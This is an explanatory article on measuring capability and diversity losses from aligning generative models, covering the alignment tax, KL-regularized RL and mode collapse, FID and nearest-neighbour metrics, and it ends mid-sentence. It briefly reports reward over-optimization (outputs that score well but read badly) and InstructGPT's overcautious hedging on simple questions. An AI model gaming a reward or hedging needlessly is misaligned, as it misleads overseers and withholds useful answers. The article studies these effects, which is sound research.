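# Measuring what a generative model loses when it is aligned

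## What can a generative model lose when it is aligned?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data resembling the data it learned from. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over all possible outputs y and draws one at random from that distribution. The same prompt can return a different output each time, so a single output is weak evidence about the model.

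Developers first train a generative model on a very large body of existing data. The resulting base model continues text or generates images from captions in ways that roughly resemble its training data, which is often not what a user wants. Developers then use demonstrations, preferences or rewards to train the model to behave as people want, which is called alignment training. People usually prefer the aligned model's outputs, but those outputs can be more alike than the base model's, and the aligned model can be worse at tasks that the base model handled.

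### How alignment training works

Most pipelines for aligning language models combine up to three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. In preference optimisation, it trains on comparisons in which a judge has seen two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known of these methods, raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring function gives each a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a second network trained to predict human choices, called a reward model, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

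*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that many later ones resemble. The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. They called the result InstructGPT.

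A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that chases its score without restraint can end up with outputs that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Write p for that reference model and q for the model in training. For a given prompt, RL then maximises the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of

r(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) )

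where r is the reward. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts probability on outputs that are rare under p. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. In InstructGPT the reference was the SFT model, so the penalty offered no protection to anything that fine-tuning had already removed from GPT-3.

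### The alignment tax

Two early papers measured the "alignment tax" in language models. In one of them, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They tested mild interventions. They either put a long prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, before each task, or trained the model to imitate its own behaviour under that prompt. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better with it (reported under "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses"). On Lambada, a language benchmark, they found a small tax at every model size. Formatting details changed the Lambada score far more than the prompt did, so a small tax may be hard to detect. They also cautioned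 that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Yet after plain RL, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. The team called this an alignment tax and argued that a high tax encourages people to use more capable but unaligned models.

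Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the RL updates reduced the performance drops on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Raising β, the KL penalty coefficient, should have been enough if distance from the reference model were the only problem, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. So a model can lose a skill even when its KL divergence from its starting point is small.

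In both papers, "tax" means a loss of capability. In the wider sense, an alignment tax is any capability or diversity a model loses because developers aligned it.

### Variety, skill and intention

Alignment can reduce diversity within a prompt, which is the variation among answers to one request, and diversity across prompts, which is the variation among answers to different requests. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question has no diversity within a prompt but may have plenty across prompts. If a model's stories all differ in plot but share the same tone and tidy ending, the model lacks diversity across prompts, even though its answers to any one prompt vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarises work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both kinds. Either loss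 is easy to miss when reading single outputs. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that each text or image looks polished, and that the sameness, such as the recognisable "Midjourney look" of one image generator, appears only across a large collection.

A model can become much less varied without losing the ability to solve a task. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per problem on a set of grade-school maths questions. The base model was right on 56% of single attempts and one aligned model on 93%, but both solved nearly all the problems at least once in sixteen tries. The aligned model's sixteen answers to each problem were nearly identical.

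Some losses are the purpose of the training. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should rest on a supplied text (21% against 41%). Other losses, such as the drop on SQuAD, are unintended. One intervention often causes both kinds. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modeling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated that text with toxicity. An intended change can also go too far. The InstructGPT team had told its contractors to reward humility, and suspected that this was why the model hedged even on simple questions with fairly clear answers. Scores computed from outputs can't determine whether a loss was intended unless someone has first said what the training was for.

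### Why some narrowing is expected

For RL with a KL penalty, one can calculate what perfect training would produce. For a single prompt, define

q\*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

average reward − β · KL(q, p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, q\*)

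The term β · log Z does not depend on q. The last term is never positive and is zero only when q equals q\*. The best possible model is therefore q\*, whose probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, with rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, and β = 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies an output's probability by exp(2), about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. For simplicity, the base model is the reference.

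| Output | Base probability | Reward | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 2.956 | 0.540 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.018 |

Entropy measures this narrowing as the sum of −q(y) · log q(y) over the outputs, with natural logarithms. Its exponential is the effective number of outputs, which is how many equally likely outputs would be just as unpredictable. This number is 4 for four equally likely outputs and 1 for a single certain output. Here it falls from 3.60 to 2.44. The fall is part of the exact solution to the problem that the developers posed, not the result of a training error. With β close to zero, C and D have almost no probability and the effective number approaches 1.98, just short of 2 because A stays more likely than B. Whether that is harmful depends on whether C and D were errors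 or just less popular.

### Compared with what?

A measured loss is always a distance from some reference distribution, and there are three candidates. The first is real data, such as photographs or human writing. Comparing the model's outputs with real data shows how realistic they are, but it mixes the effects of alignment with flaws the base model already had. The second is the base model's own outputs, which isolate the effect of alignment, but every wanted change then counts as a departure. The third is a stated target, which describes what the outputs should look like after training. It is the only reference we can use to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, but it is also the hardest to write down for something like a poem.

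The four-output example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose all four outputs are equally common in real data, and the developers' target is an even split between A and B. The distance below is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Reference distribution | Distance of base model | Distance of aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Real data (0.25 each) | 0.200 | 0.445 |
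| Base model | 0 | 0.245 |
| Stated target (A and B, 0.5 each) | 0.300 | 0.095 |

The aligned model looks badly damaged when compared with real data but is clearly better when compared with the target, and both results are correct. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the reward is positive wherever the reference model gives an output too little probability and negative wherever it gives too much. The optimum under that reward is exactly the desired distribution, so all of the movement away from the reference model is correction.

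Real models show the same split. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories written by base and aligned versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The effective number of dissimilar stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the aligned models, but an AI judge preferred the aligned models' stories in more than 97% of pairwise comparisons with the base model's. The aligned models are therefore better for a reader who wants one good story but much worse for someone who wants sixteen different ones.

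### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2026, draw a stronger conclusion from the formula for q\*. (Mode collapse is another name for diversity collapse, a large fall in diversity after training.) They argue that under common settings the objective produces collapse by construction, so that perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would still yield a narrow model. The argument compares any two outputs, a and b. Dividing their optimal probabilities cancels Z:

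q\*(a) / q\*(b) = p(a) / p(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

When β is small, the exponential term outweighs everything else even if rewards differ only slightly. At β = 0.001, which the team describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally common before alignment. If a reward model scores two good, equally common poems at 0.9 and 0.8, the aligned model will almost never produce the second.

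When rewards are equal, as when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the example, the ratio of A to B stayed at 4 to 3. Likewise, a correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the distribution used for comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues state a target: they count a solution as multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. The optimum does not meet that target, but neither did the reference model, and the relative probabilities of the correct answers have not changed from that model.

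The team's simplest experiment showed a greater loss of diversity than the formula predicts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula predicts that the original imbalance should stay the same, but these runs either made it total or reversed it by settling on 2. Something in the training process, besides the optimum, was narrowing these models.

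The proposed repair, which follows from the ratio, raises the reward of each good but rare output by just enough to offset its rarity. In the four-output example, adding 0.14 to the reward of B would make A and B equally likely. With this change, many runs of the integer task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Ordinary RL caused less collapse in a test on open-ended chat. It raised the reward substantially, but the average number of distinct answers among ten fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with another, and both differences are well within the standard error of about 0.25. The average distance in meaning between answers fell by about an eighth, while variety of wording rose. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong for the chat results.

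Other papers explain mode collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. That probability can still be tiny. With β at 0.05, output C in the example keeps a probability of about six in ten billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term opposes. This fits the formula, in which a weaker penalty gives a sharper optimum when rewards differ. Removing the penalty does not help either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) includes a proof that every distribution over correct answers is then equally good, so a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well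 as one that produces a hundred. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that replacing the usual KL term with another measure of distance can mitigate collapse, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the type of KL matters less than β and the rewards.

The argument's larger limit is that it considers only the end point of ideal training, one prompt at a time. Actual training stops before that point and may follow a different path. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a feedback loop: correct solutions that are already common appear more often in the model's samples, so training reinforces them more often. They trained a maths model for 20 passes over its problems. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised success on a single try from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut the chance of at least one success in 256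 tries from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training on one prompt can also change the model's answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RL reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where training had no correct answer to reinforce.

Much of the narrowing may also happen before RL begins. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of Olmo 3's answers after each stage of training, using the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. Embeddings are the lists of numbers by which a pretrained network represents texts. The version that learned long reasoning from the outputs of two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RL. A version with more varied training data lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages.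 Models that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93% on average. Olmo's RL stage used no KL penalty, so these figures do not test the formula for q\*. The first two versions also differ in more than their training data, since the second began from the fine-tuned checkpoint of the first. Still, the figures show that the measured loss depends heavily on which checkpoint is the baseline. Anyone who compared the finished reasoning model with its own SFT checkpoint would have found almost no loss of diversity, although that checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's.

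## What does a worse FID after alignment mean?

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the most common measure of how far an image model's output is from a reference distribution. It compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images, usually real photographs, and gives a single number that is lower when the two sets are closer. Preference training sometimes makes FID worse. The rise can come from lost diversity, from a change of style that the developers wanted, or from details of the measurement. These causes can't be distinguished from FID alone, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean that training damaged the model.

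### How the score works

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing images. Moving a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel value, even though the image looks almost the same to a viewer. FID therefore uses embeddings from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. An image's embedding is the list of 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a class, so each image becomes a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

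An evaluator embeds both sets of images, typically tens of thousands in each, and computes two summaries per set. The mean μ is the average embedding. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and how each pair varies together. With r for the reference images and g for the generated ones,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2 (Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that its mean and covariance describe completely. The result is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other.

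If the embedding had only one dimension, the covariances would be ordinary variances and the formula would shrink to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Take a reference set with mean 0 and spread 1.

| Generated images | Mean | Spread | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the diversity, same average look | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Full diversity, different average look | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
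| More diversity than the reference | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Some narrowing and some shift | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Only two outputs, at −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An FID of 0.25 can come from a model that has lost half its diversity, one that has only changed its style, or one that has become more varied. A model that can produce only two images gets a perfect score if their mean and spread match the reference. FID can also improve while diversity falls. For a reference with mean 0 and spread 1, if training moves a model from mean 0.5 and spread 1 to mean 0 and spread 0.6, FID drops from 0.25 to 0.16 even though the model has lost 40% of its spread.

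### A rise under four preference methods

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the problem in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their method, DDSPO, applies preference training to each of those steps. They compared it with Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to diffusion models, with a related method called DSPO, and with a version of DSPO that uses their stepwise targets.

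The team built its preference pairs without asking people to choose between images. They took 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, and deleted 40% to 70% of the words from a copy of each. The image from the full prompt counted as preferred and the image from the damaged prompt as rejected. For FID, they generated 30,000 images from the captions in MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and compared them with the photographs. GenEval, a separate benchmark, checks whether an image matches the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in its prompt.

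| Model | FID | GenEval | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 13.05 | 0.4245 | 36.76 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 18.02 | 0.4841 | 36.64 |
| DSPO | 18.28 | 0.4841 | 35.87 |
| DSPO with stepwise targets | 17.12 | 0.4978 | 37.47 |
| DDSPO | 16.39 | 0.5045 | 38.10 |

All four methods made the model better at following prompts and moved its images further from COCO. The Inception Score rises when the Inception network classifies individual images confidently and when the whole set covers many classes. It stayed within 4% of the base model's value, so there is no sign that whole categories of image disappeared. But the score would not detect a loss of variety within a category, such as all dogs looking the same.

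Kim and colleagues attribute the rise in FID partly to the training prompts, which are unlike COCO captions. As evidence, they compared images generated from DiffusionDB prompts with the COCO photographs. The FID was 64.06, compared with 13.05 for images generated from COCO prompts. This shows that the two sets of prompts call for very different images. But the explanation also requires aligned models to produce images closer to the DiffusionDB ones when given COCO captions, and the comparison doesn't show that. One could test the explanation directly by repeating the training with COCO-like captions and checking whether FID still rises, or by measuring whether the images aligned models generate from COCO captions have moved towards the DiffusionDB images.

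Another possible explanation is that part of the rise reflects a real loss of diversity. Training the model to move away from the damaged prompt resembles classifier-free guidance, which pushes each image harder towards its prompt during generation. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, describe guidance as improving quality but reducing diversity. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, note that stronger guidance steadily worsens FID against COCO for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Kim and colleagues trained a model directly on a guidance-style target, its GenEval score fell to 0.3196, so DDSPO is not just a form of guidance. But GenEval measures prompt-following, so this result doesn't show whether the aligned models lost diversity in the way that guided models do. The published numbers are compatible with either explanation, or with a mixture.

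### When people and FID disagree

FID conflicted with human judgement before these methods existed. In 2023, Podell and colleagues introduced SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and asked people to pick their favourite image from several models. SDXL won 36.93% of the votes on its own and another 48.44% with an extra refinement stage, while the two older models got 7.91% and 6.71%. Yet SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations on 10,000 COCO captions. Podell and colleagues concluded that text-to-image models need additional evaluation scores. SDXL differs from its predecessors in size, architecture and training data, so the result is weak evidence about alignment, but it shows that a worse COCO FID doesn't prove a model's images are worse.

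*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids differences between models by comparing images that all came from Stable Diffusion. The researchers collected 98,807 images from a public chat channel where users typed a prompt, received several images and chose one to refine. Their reference set was the closest real image to each of 10,000 prompts. The chosen and rejected images had practically the same FID. Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons: networks like Inception respond more to texture than to shape, so they can miss a deformed hand; training on ImageNet photographs prepares them poorly for oil paintings and cyborgs; and FID ignores the prompt. The third reason follows from the formula, since shuffling the images among the prompts would leave FID exactly the same.

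The largest study of the disagreement is *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). It tested 41 generative models on four datasets: CIFAR10 (small everyday images), ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN (bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training data, and judged whether it was real. They gave 207,000 answers. A model's human error rate is the share of images that people got wrong, so a higher rate means more realistic images.

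Outside CIFAR10, no common score based on Inception embeddings correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they were level with the best of the others. Yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family in which one network generates images and a second tries to detect them. Low diversity did not explain the disagreement, although FID, unlike the human test, takes diversity into account. The team measured the diversity of the ImageNet models class by class with the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of distinct images from their pairwise similarities. One GAN, GigaGAN, was much further from the training data's diversity than most diffusion models were and still had a better FID.

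Stein and colleagues traced the problem largely to the embedding. They mapped which parts of an image influenced the distance and found that, with Inception on the face dataset, these parts mostly lay outside the face. DINOv2, which was trained on a large image collection without class labels, was the best of the networks they tried in place of Inception. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings, or FD-DINOv2, followed the human error rate much more closely than FID did.

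This is good evidence for using DINOv2 to measure realism, but alignment also raises a worry about diversity. None of the 41 models had gone through preference training, and participants judged single images, which can't show whether a model's images are too alike. The study's most relevant evidence on diversity comes from the diffusion model DiT. With strong guidance, its images fooled people more often but varied less within each class than with weak guidance. Its FD-DINOv2 was also worse, so the metric did register the loss. But the strongly guided model still scored very well overall, and Stein and colleagues warn that the metric weighs fidelity more than diversity. If someone switches from Inception to DINOv2, an aligned model's score could therefore worsen less partly because the new metric is less sensitive to lost diversity.

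### The choice of reference images

FID depends on the reference images as well as the embedding. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several reference datasets, varying the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human ratings. As the images got better, FID improved against two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which cover many kinds of scene.

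Lee and Pak attribute the difference to the shape of each reference set in embedding space. They measured how tightly the images in each set cluster (density) and how many directions they spread across (effective rank). Density accounted for 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66%. The pattern held with DINOv2 embeddings and with KID, a score that uses a different distance from FID's Fréchet distance.

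They also compared FID with precision, the share of generated images that lie near real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie near generated ones. On CelebA-HQ, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. Recall accounted for more than precision on Flickr30K (85% versus 31%) and COCO (83% versus 68%). A worse FID against a broad reference set may therefore reflect reduced coverage more than worse individual images, which is some reason to take the DDSPO increases seriously.

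The evidence is limited to six datasets, and the two measures mostly separate the face sets from the rest. MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney images, is less dense than COCO and has a slightly higher effective rank, so FID should have worsened more there than on COCO. Instead, the change in FID was between those for the face sets and the broad datasets. The evidence also comes from varying the denoising steps, which is a much gentler change than preference training.

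Lee and Kim also split FID into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space, which add up to the total. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps, FID against COCO was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. Using CLIP, a network that embeds text and images in a shared space, they matched this direction fairly well to "composition simplicity", which runs from cluttered scenes to single subjects. The generated images had shifted towards single subjects. Along the second direction, related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the real and generated images had the same average, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance. So one FID value included both a change of style and a loss of diversity, which the one-dimensional formula does not distinguish.

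Between 15 and 50 steps, two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the simplicity direction. Over the same range, the generated images lost about 1.5% of their variance across roughly 1,600 minor directions, but this loss lowered FID. The same method could show whether the DDSPO models' scores rose because the average image moved or because the images became more alike.

### Sample size and image files

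FID also depends on how many images are used to compute it. Even two sets of images from the same model score above zero, because their means and covariances differ by chance and a difference in either direction adds to the distance. The covariance matrix is the hardest part to estimate because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian data the upward bias can grow as d²/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples, so doubling the sample roughly halves the bias.

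Using the same number of images for both models doesn't solve this, because the size of the bias depends on the generator, as *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) showed. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gave examples in which the model closer to the reference usually gets the worse score, and proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. In the one-dimensional example, with Gaussian data and an exactly known reference, the bias is about 1.5/n for a model with spread 1 and about 0.5/n for a model with spread 0.5, so the more varied model gets the larger penalty. If real embeddings behave the same way, a small sample makes an aligned model's loss of diversity look less serious than it is.

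The usual remedy, FID∞, estimates what the score would be with unlimited images. Suppose the true FID is 10 and the bias is 60,000/n, where n is the number of images. An evaluator with 30,000 images splits them into groups of 10,000 and 20,000, which score 16 and 13 on average. Doubling the larger group's score and subtracting the smaller group's gives 2 × 13 − 16 = 10. The plain formula on all 30,000 images would give 12. The 2026 analysis introduces estimators that cancel more of the bias. On ImageNet models with Inception embeddings, one of them was as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

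Image processing can also change the score. Inception takes images of one fixed size, so software must first resize them, and common resizing functions give different results. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the choice of function can change which checkpoint looks best. In one test, lightly compressing the outputs of a generator trained on JPEG photographs improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48. The compression only removed information, but it presumably left the same marks on the outputs as on the reference images. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) points to clean-fid, a software library that standardises these steps. An aligned model's FID is therefore comparable with the base model's only if both were computed with the same code, reference files and number of images, which a base-model score copied from an older paper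 does not guarantee.

### Which version to use now

Recent papers often report FD-DINOv2 next to ordinary FID, as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) also lists KID and CMMD, which drop the Gaussian assumption. Ordinary FID allows comparison with older work, but FID alone can mislead. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared ImageNet's validation photographs with its training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. They then trained a generator to minimise FID directly and reached 0.72. By this score, the generated images are better than real ones, although people can still easily tell the two apart. Generators they trained on newer embeddings produced better-looking images but had a worse FID.

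Yang and colleagues propose dividing each model's distance by the distance of real validation images and averaging this ratio over several embeddings. A value of 1 means the model's images are as close as real photographs. With six embeddings, their best model scored 1.89. Averaging over several networks makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of one, but the result is still a single number.

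FD-DINOv2 uses the same formula as FID, so it shares the formula's weaknesses. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports two cases in which it gave a better score to a model that was worse on both fidelity and coverage, as measured by distances between individual generated and real images. The gaps in coverage were small (54.82 against 55.63 in the clearer case, where lower is better), so the fidelity results are the stronger evidence. FD-DINOv2 can also be too closely related to the model under test. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) includes a generator that builds its images from DINOv2 features, and warns that FD-DINOv2 is a less independent check there. The same caution should apply when a reward model and the score used to evaluate the result share a network.

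When comparing a base model with its aligned version, the most useful addition is to report the formula's mean and covariance terms separately, which requires no extra computation. If nearly all of the increase is in the mean term, the average image has moved and diversity may be intact. An increase in the covariance term shows that the spread has changed, and comparing the variances then shows whether it shrank or grew. Reporting both terms would distinguish the first three rows of the one-dimensional table. The model with only two outputs would still get a perfect score, because means and covariances don't show whether a model produces anything between those two outputs. Detecting that requires a measure based on individual images and their neighbours.

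## Can precision, recall, density and coverage separate lost diversity from lost quality?

Precision, recall, density and coverage compare outputs with their nearest neighbours in embedding space. Researchers use precision and density to measure fidelity, which is how much individual outputs look like acceptable members of the reference distribution, and recall and coverage to measure diversity. If alignment makes a model's outputs more alike without making any of them worse, precision and density should hold steady while recall and coverage fall. This often happens, but blur, a change of style or a few strange outputs can make the scores misleading, and even two samples from the same model can score well below 1.

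### Balls around samples

An evaluator starts with embeddings of N reference samples and M generated samples, and draws a ball around each one that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The balls are smaller where samples are more crowded, and each set's balls together roughly outline the region its distribution occupies. Let d(x, y) be the distance between a reference sample x and a generated sample y, and let R(x) and G(y) be the radii of the balls around them.

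| Score | Balls around | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Reference samples | Share of y with d(x, y) ≤ R(x) for at least one x |
| Density | Reference samples | Number of pairs (x, y) with d(x, y) ≤ R(x), divided by k · M |
| Recall | Generated samples | Share of x with d(x, y) ≤ G(y) for at least one y |
| Coverage | Reference samples | Share of x with d(x, y) ≤ R(x) for at least one y |

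Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced this form of precision and recall in 2019. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues added density and coverage because outliers distort precision and recall. An outlier is far from its neighbours, so the ball around it is large. Density counts how many balls around reference samples contain each generated sample, so a single outlier's ball adds little. Coverage uses only balls around reference samples, because models tend to produce more outliers than real data contains.

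Suppose the reference points lie on a line, with photographs of cats at 0, 1 and 2 and photographs of dogs at 10, 11 and 12. With k = 1, every reference ball has radius 1. The table gives the scores for four possible models, counting a point on the edge of a ball as inside it.

| Generated points | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
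| The same, with 2.2 replaced by 20 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4, 5, 6, 14, 15, 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model produces good cats but no dogs, and the scores correctly separate its quality from its lost diversity. Its density is above 1 because its points cluster where several reference balls overlap.

In the second row, the outlier at 20 has its nearest generated neighbour at 1.7, so the outlier's ball has radius 18.3. The ball stretches from 1.7 to 38.3 and contains every dog. Recall therefore rises from 0.50 to 1.00, although the model still can't produce a dog, while coverage stays at 0.50.

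The third model makes six near-copies of one cat. Recall falls because the balls around the generated cats are now tiny. Coverage doesn't change, because the ball around each of the three reference cats still contains at least one generated cat.

The last model is exactly as varied as the reference, but it scores zero on all four metrics because every point is shifted by 4. When the base model is the reference, a deliberate change of style could have a similar effect, and low precision would then not mean low quality.

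### Why a perfect model doesn't score 1

The noise floor is the score from comparing two independent samples from the same model. For a distance such as FID, it is somewhat above zero. For recall and coverage, it is below 1, and only a score lower than that is evidence of a loss.

For coverage, one can calculate the ceiling. Take a reference sample x and pool the other reference samples with the generated ones. Coverage misses x only if its k nearest neighbours in the pool are all reference samples. When both sets come from the same distribution, every ordering of the pool is equally likely, which gives

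expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

With large sets of equal size, each neighbour is a reference sample about half the time, so the formula approaches 1 − 1/2^k. The formula doesn't depend on the type of data or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 and 10,000 samples in each set, which gives a ceiling of about 0.97. With six points in each set and k = 1, as in the example on the line, the ceiling is 0.55, so a coverage of 0.50 would not be evidence of a loss.

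Precision and recall have no such formula, and their ceilings depend on the data. Naeem and colleagues compared samples from two identical bell-shaped distributions in 64 dimensions. Precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97. Taking 1 as the ceiling for recall would therefore make a perfect model appear to have lost a third of its diversity.

### Outputs that become rare, and outputs that become alike

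Alignment often makes an output rarer without making it impossible, and the reasoning behind the coverage formula also applies then. If a model produces some kind of image at r times the reference rate, and those images are otherwise unchanged, the expected coverage of that kind in large samples is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k.

| How often the model produces this kind of image | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
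| As often as the reference | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Half as often | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| One tenth as often | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

A larger k brings the ceiling closer to 1 but also hides bigger losses. Generating more images has the same effect. Generating two images per reference image instead of one doubles r, so coverage rises even though the model is the same. A comparison between a base model and its aligned version should therefore use the same k, reference set and number of outputs for both.

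Recall can be even less sensitive to rarity. In one test by Naeem and colleagues, the reference had ten clusters and the generated samples gradually concentrated on one of them. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not reflect the shift until that cluster held 90% of the generated samples. This is probably because the few generated samples left in each of the other clusters lie far apart, so their balls are large and still contain most of the reference samples there.

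The formal definition of recall has a related weakness, which Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. Formally, recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model can produce at all. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so its exact recall is always 1. An older definition, from 2018, compares probabilities instead. With p for the reference, q for the model and a chosen threshold λ,

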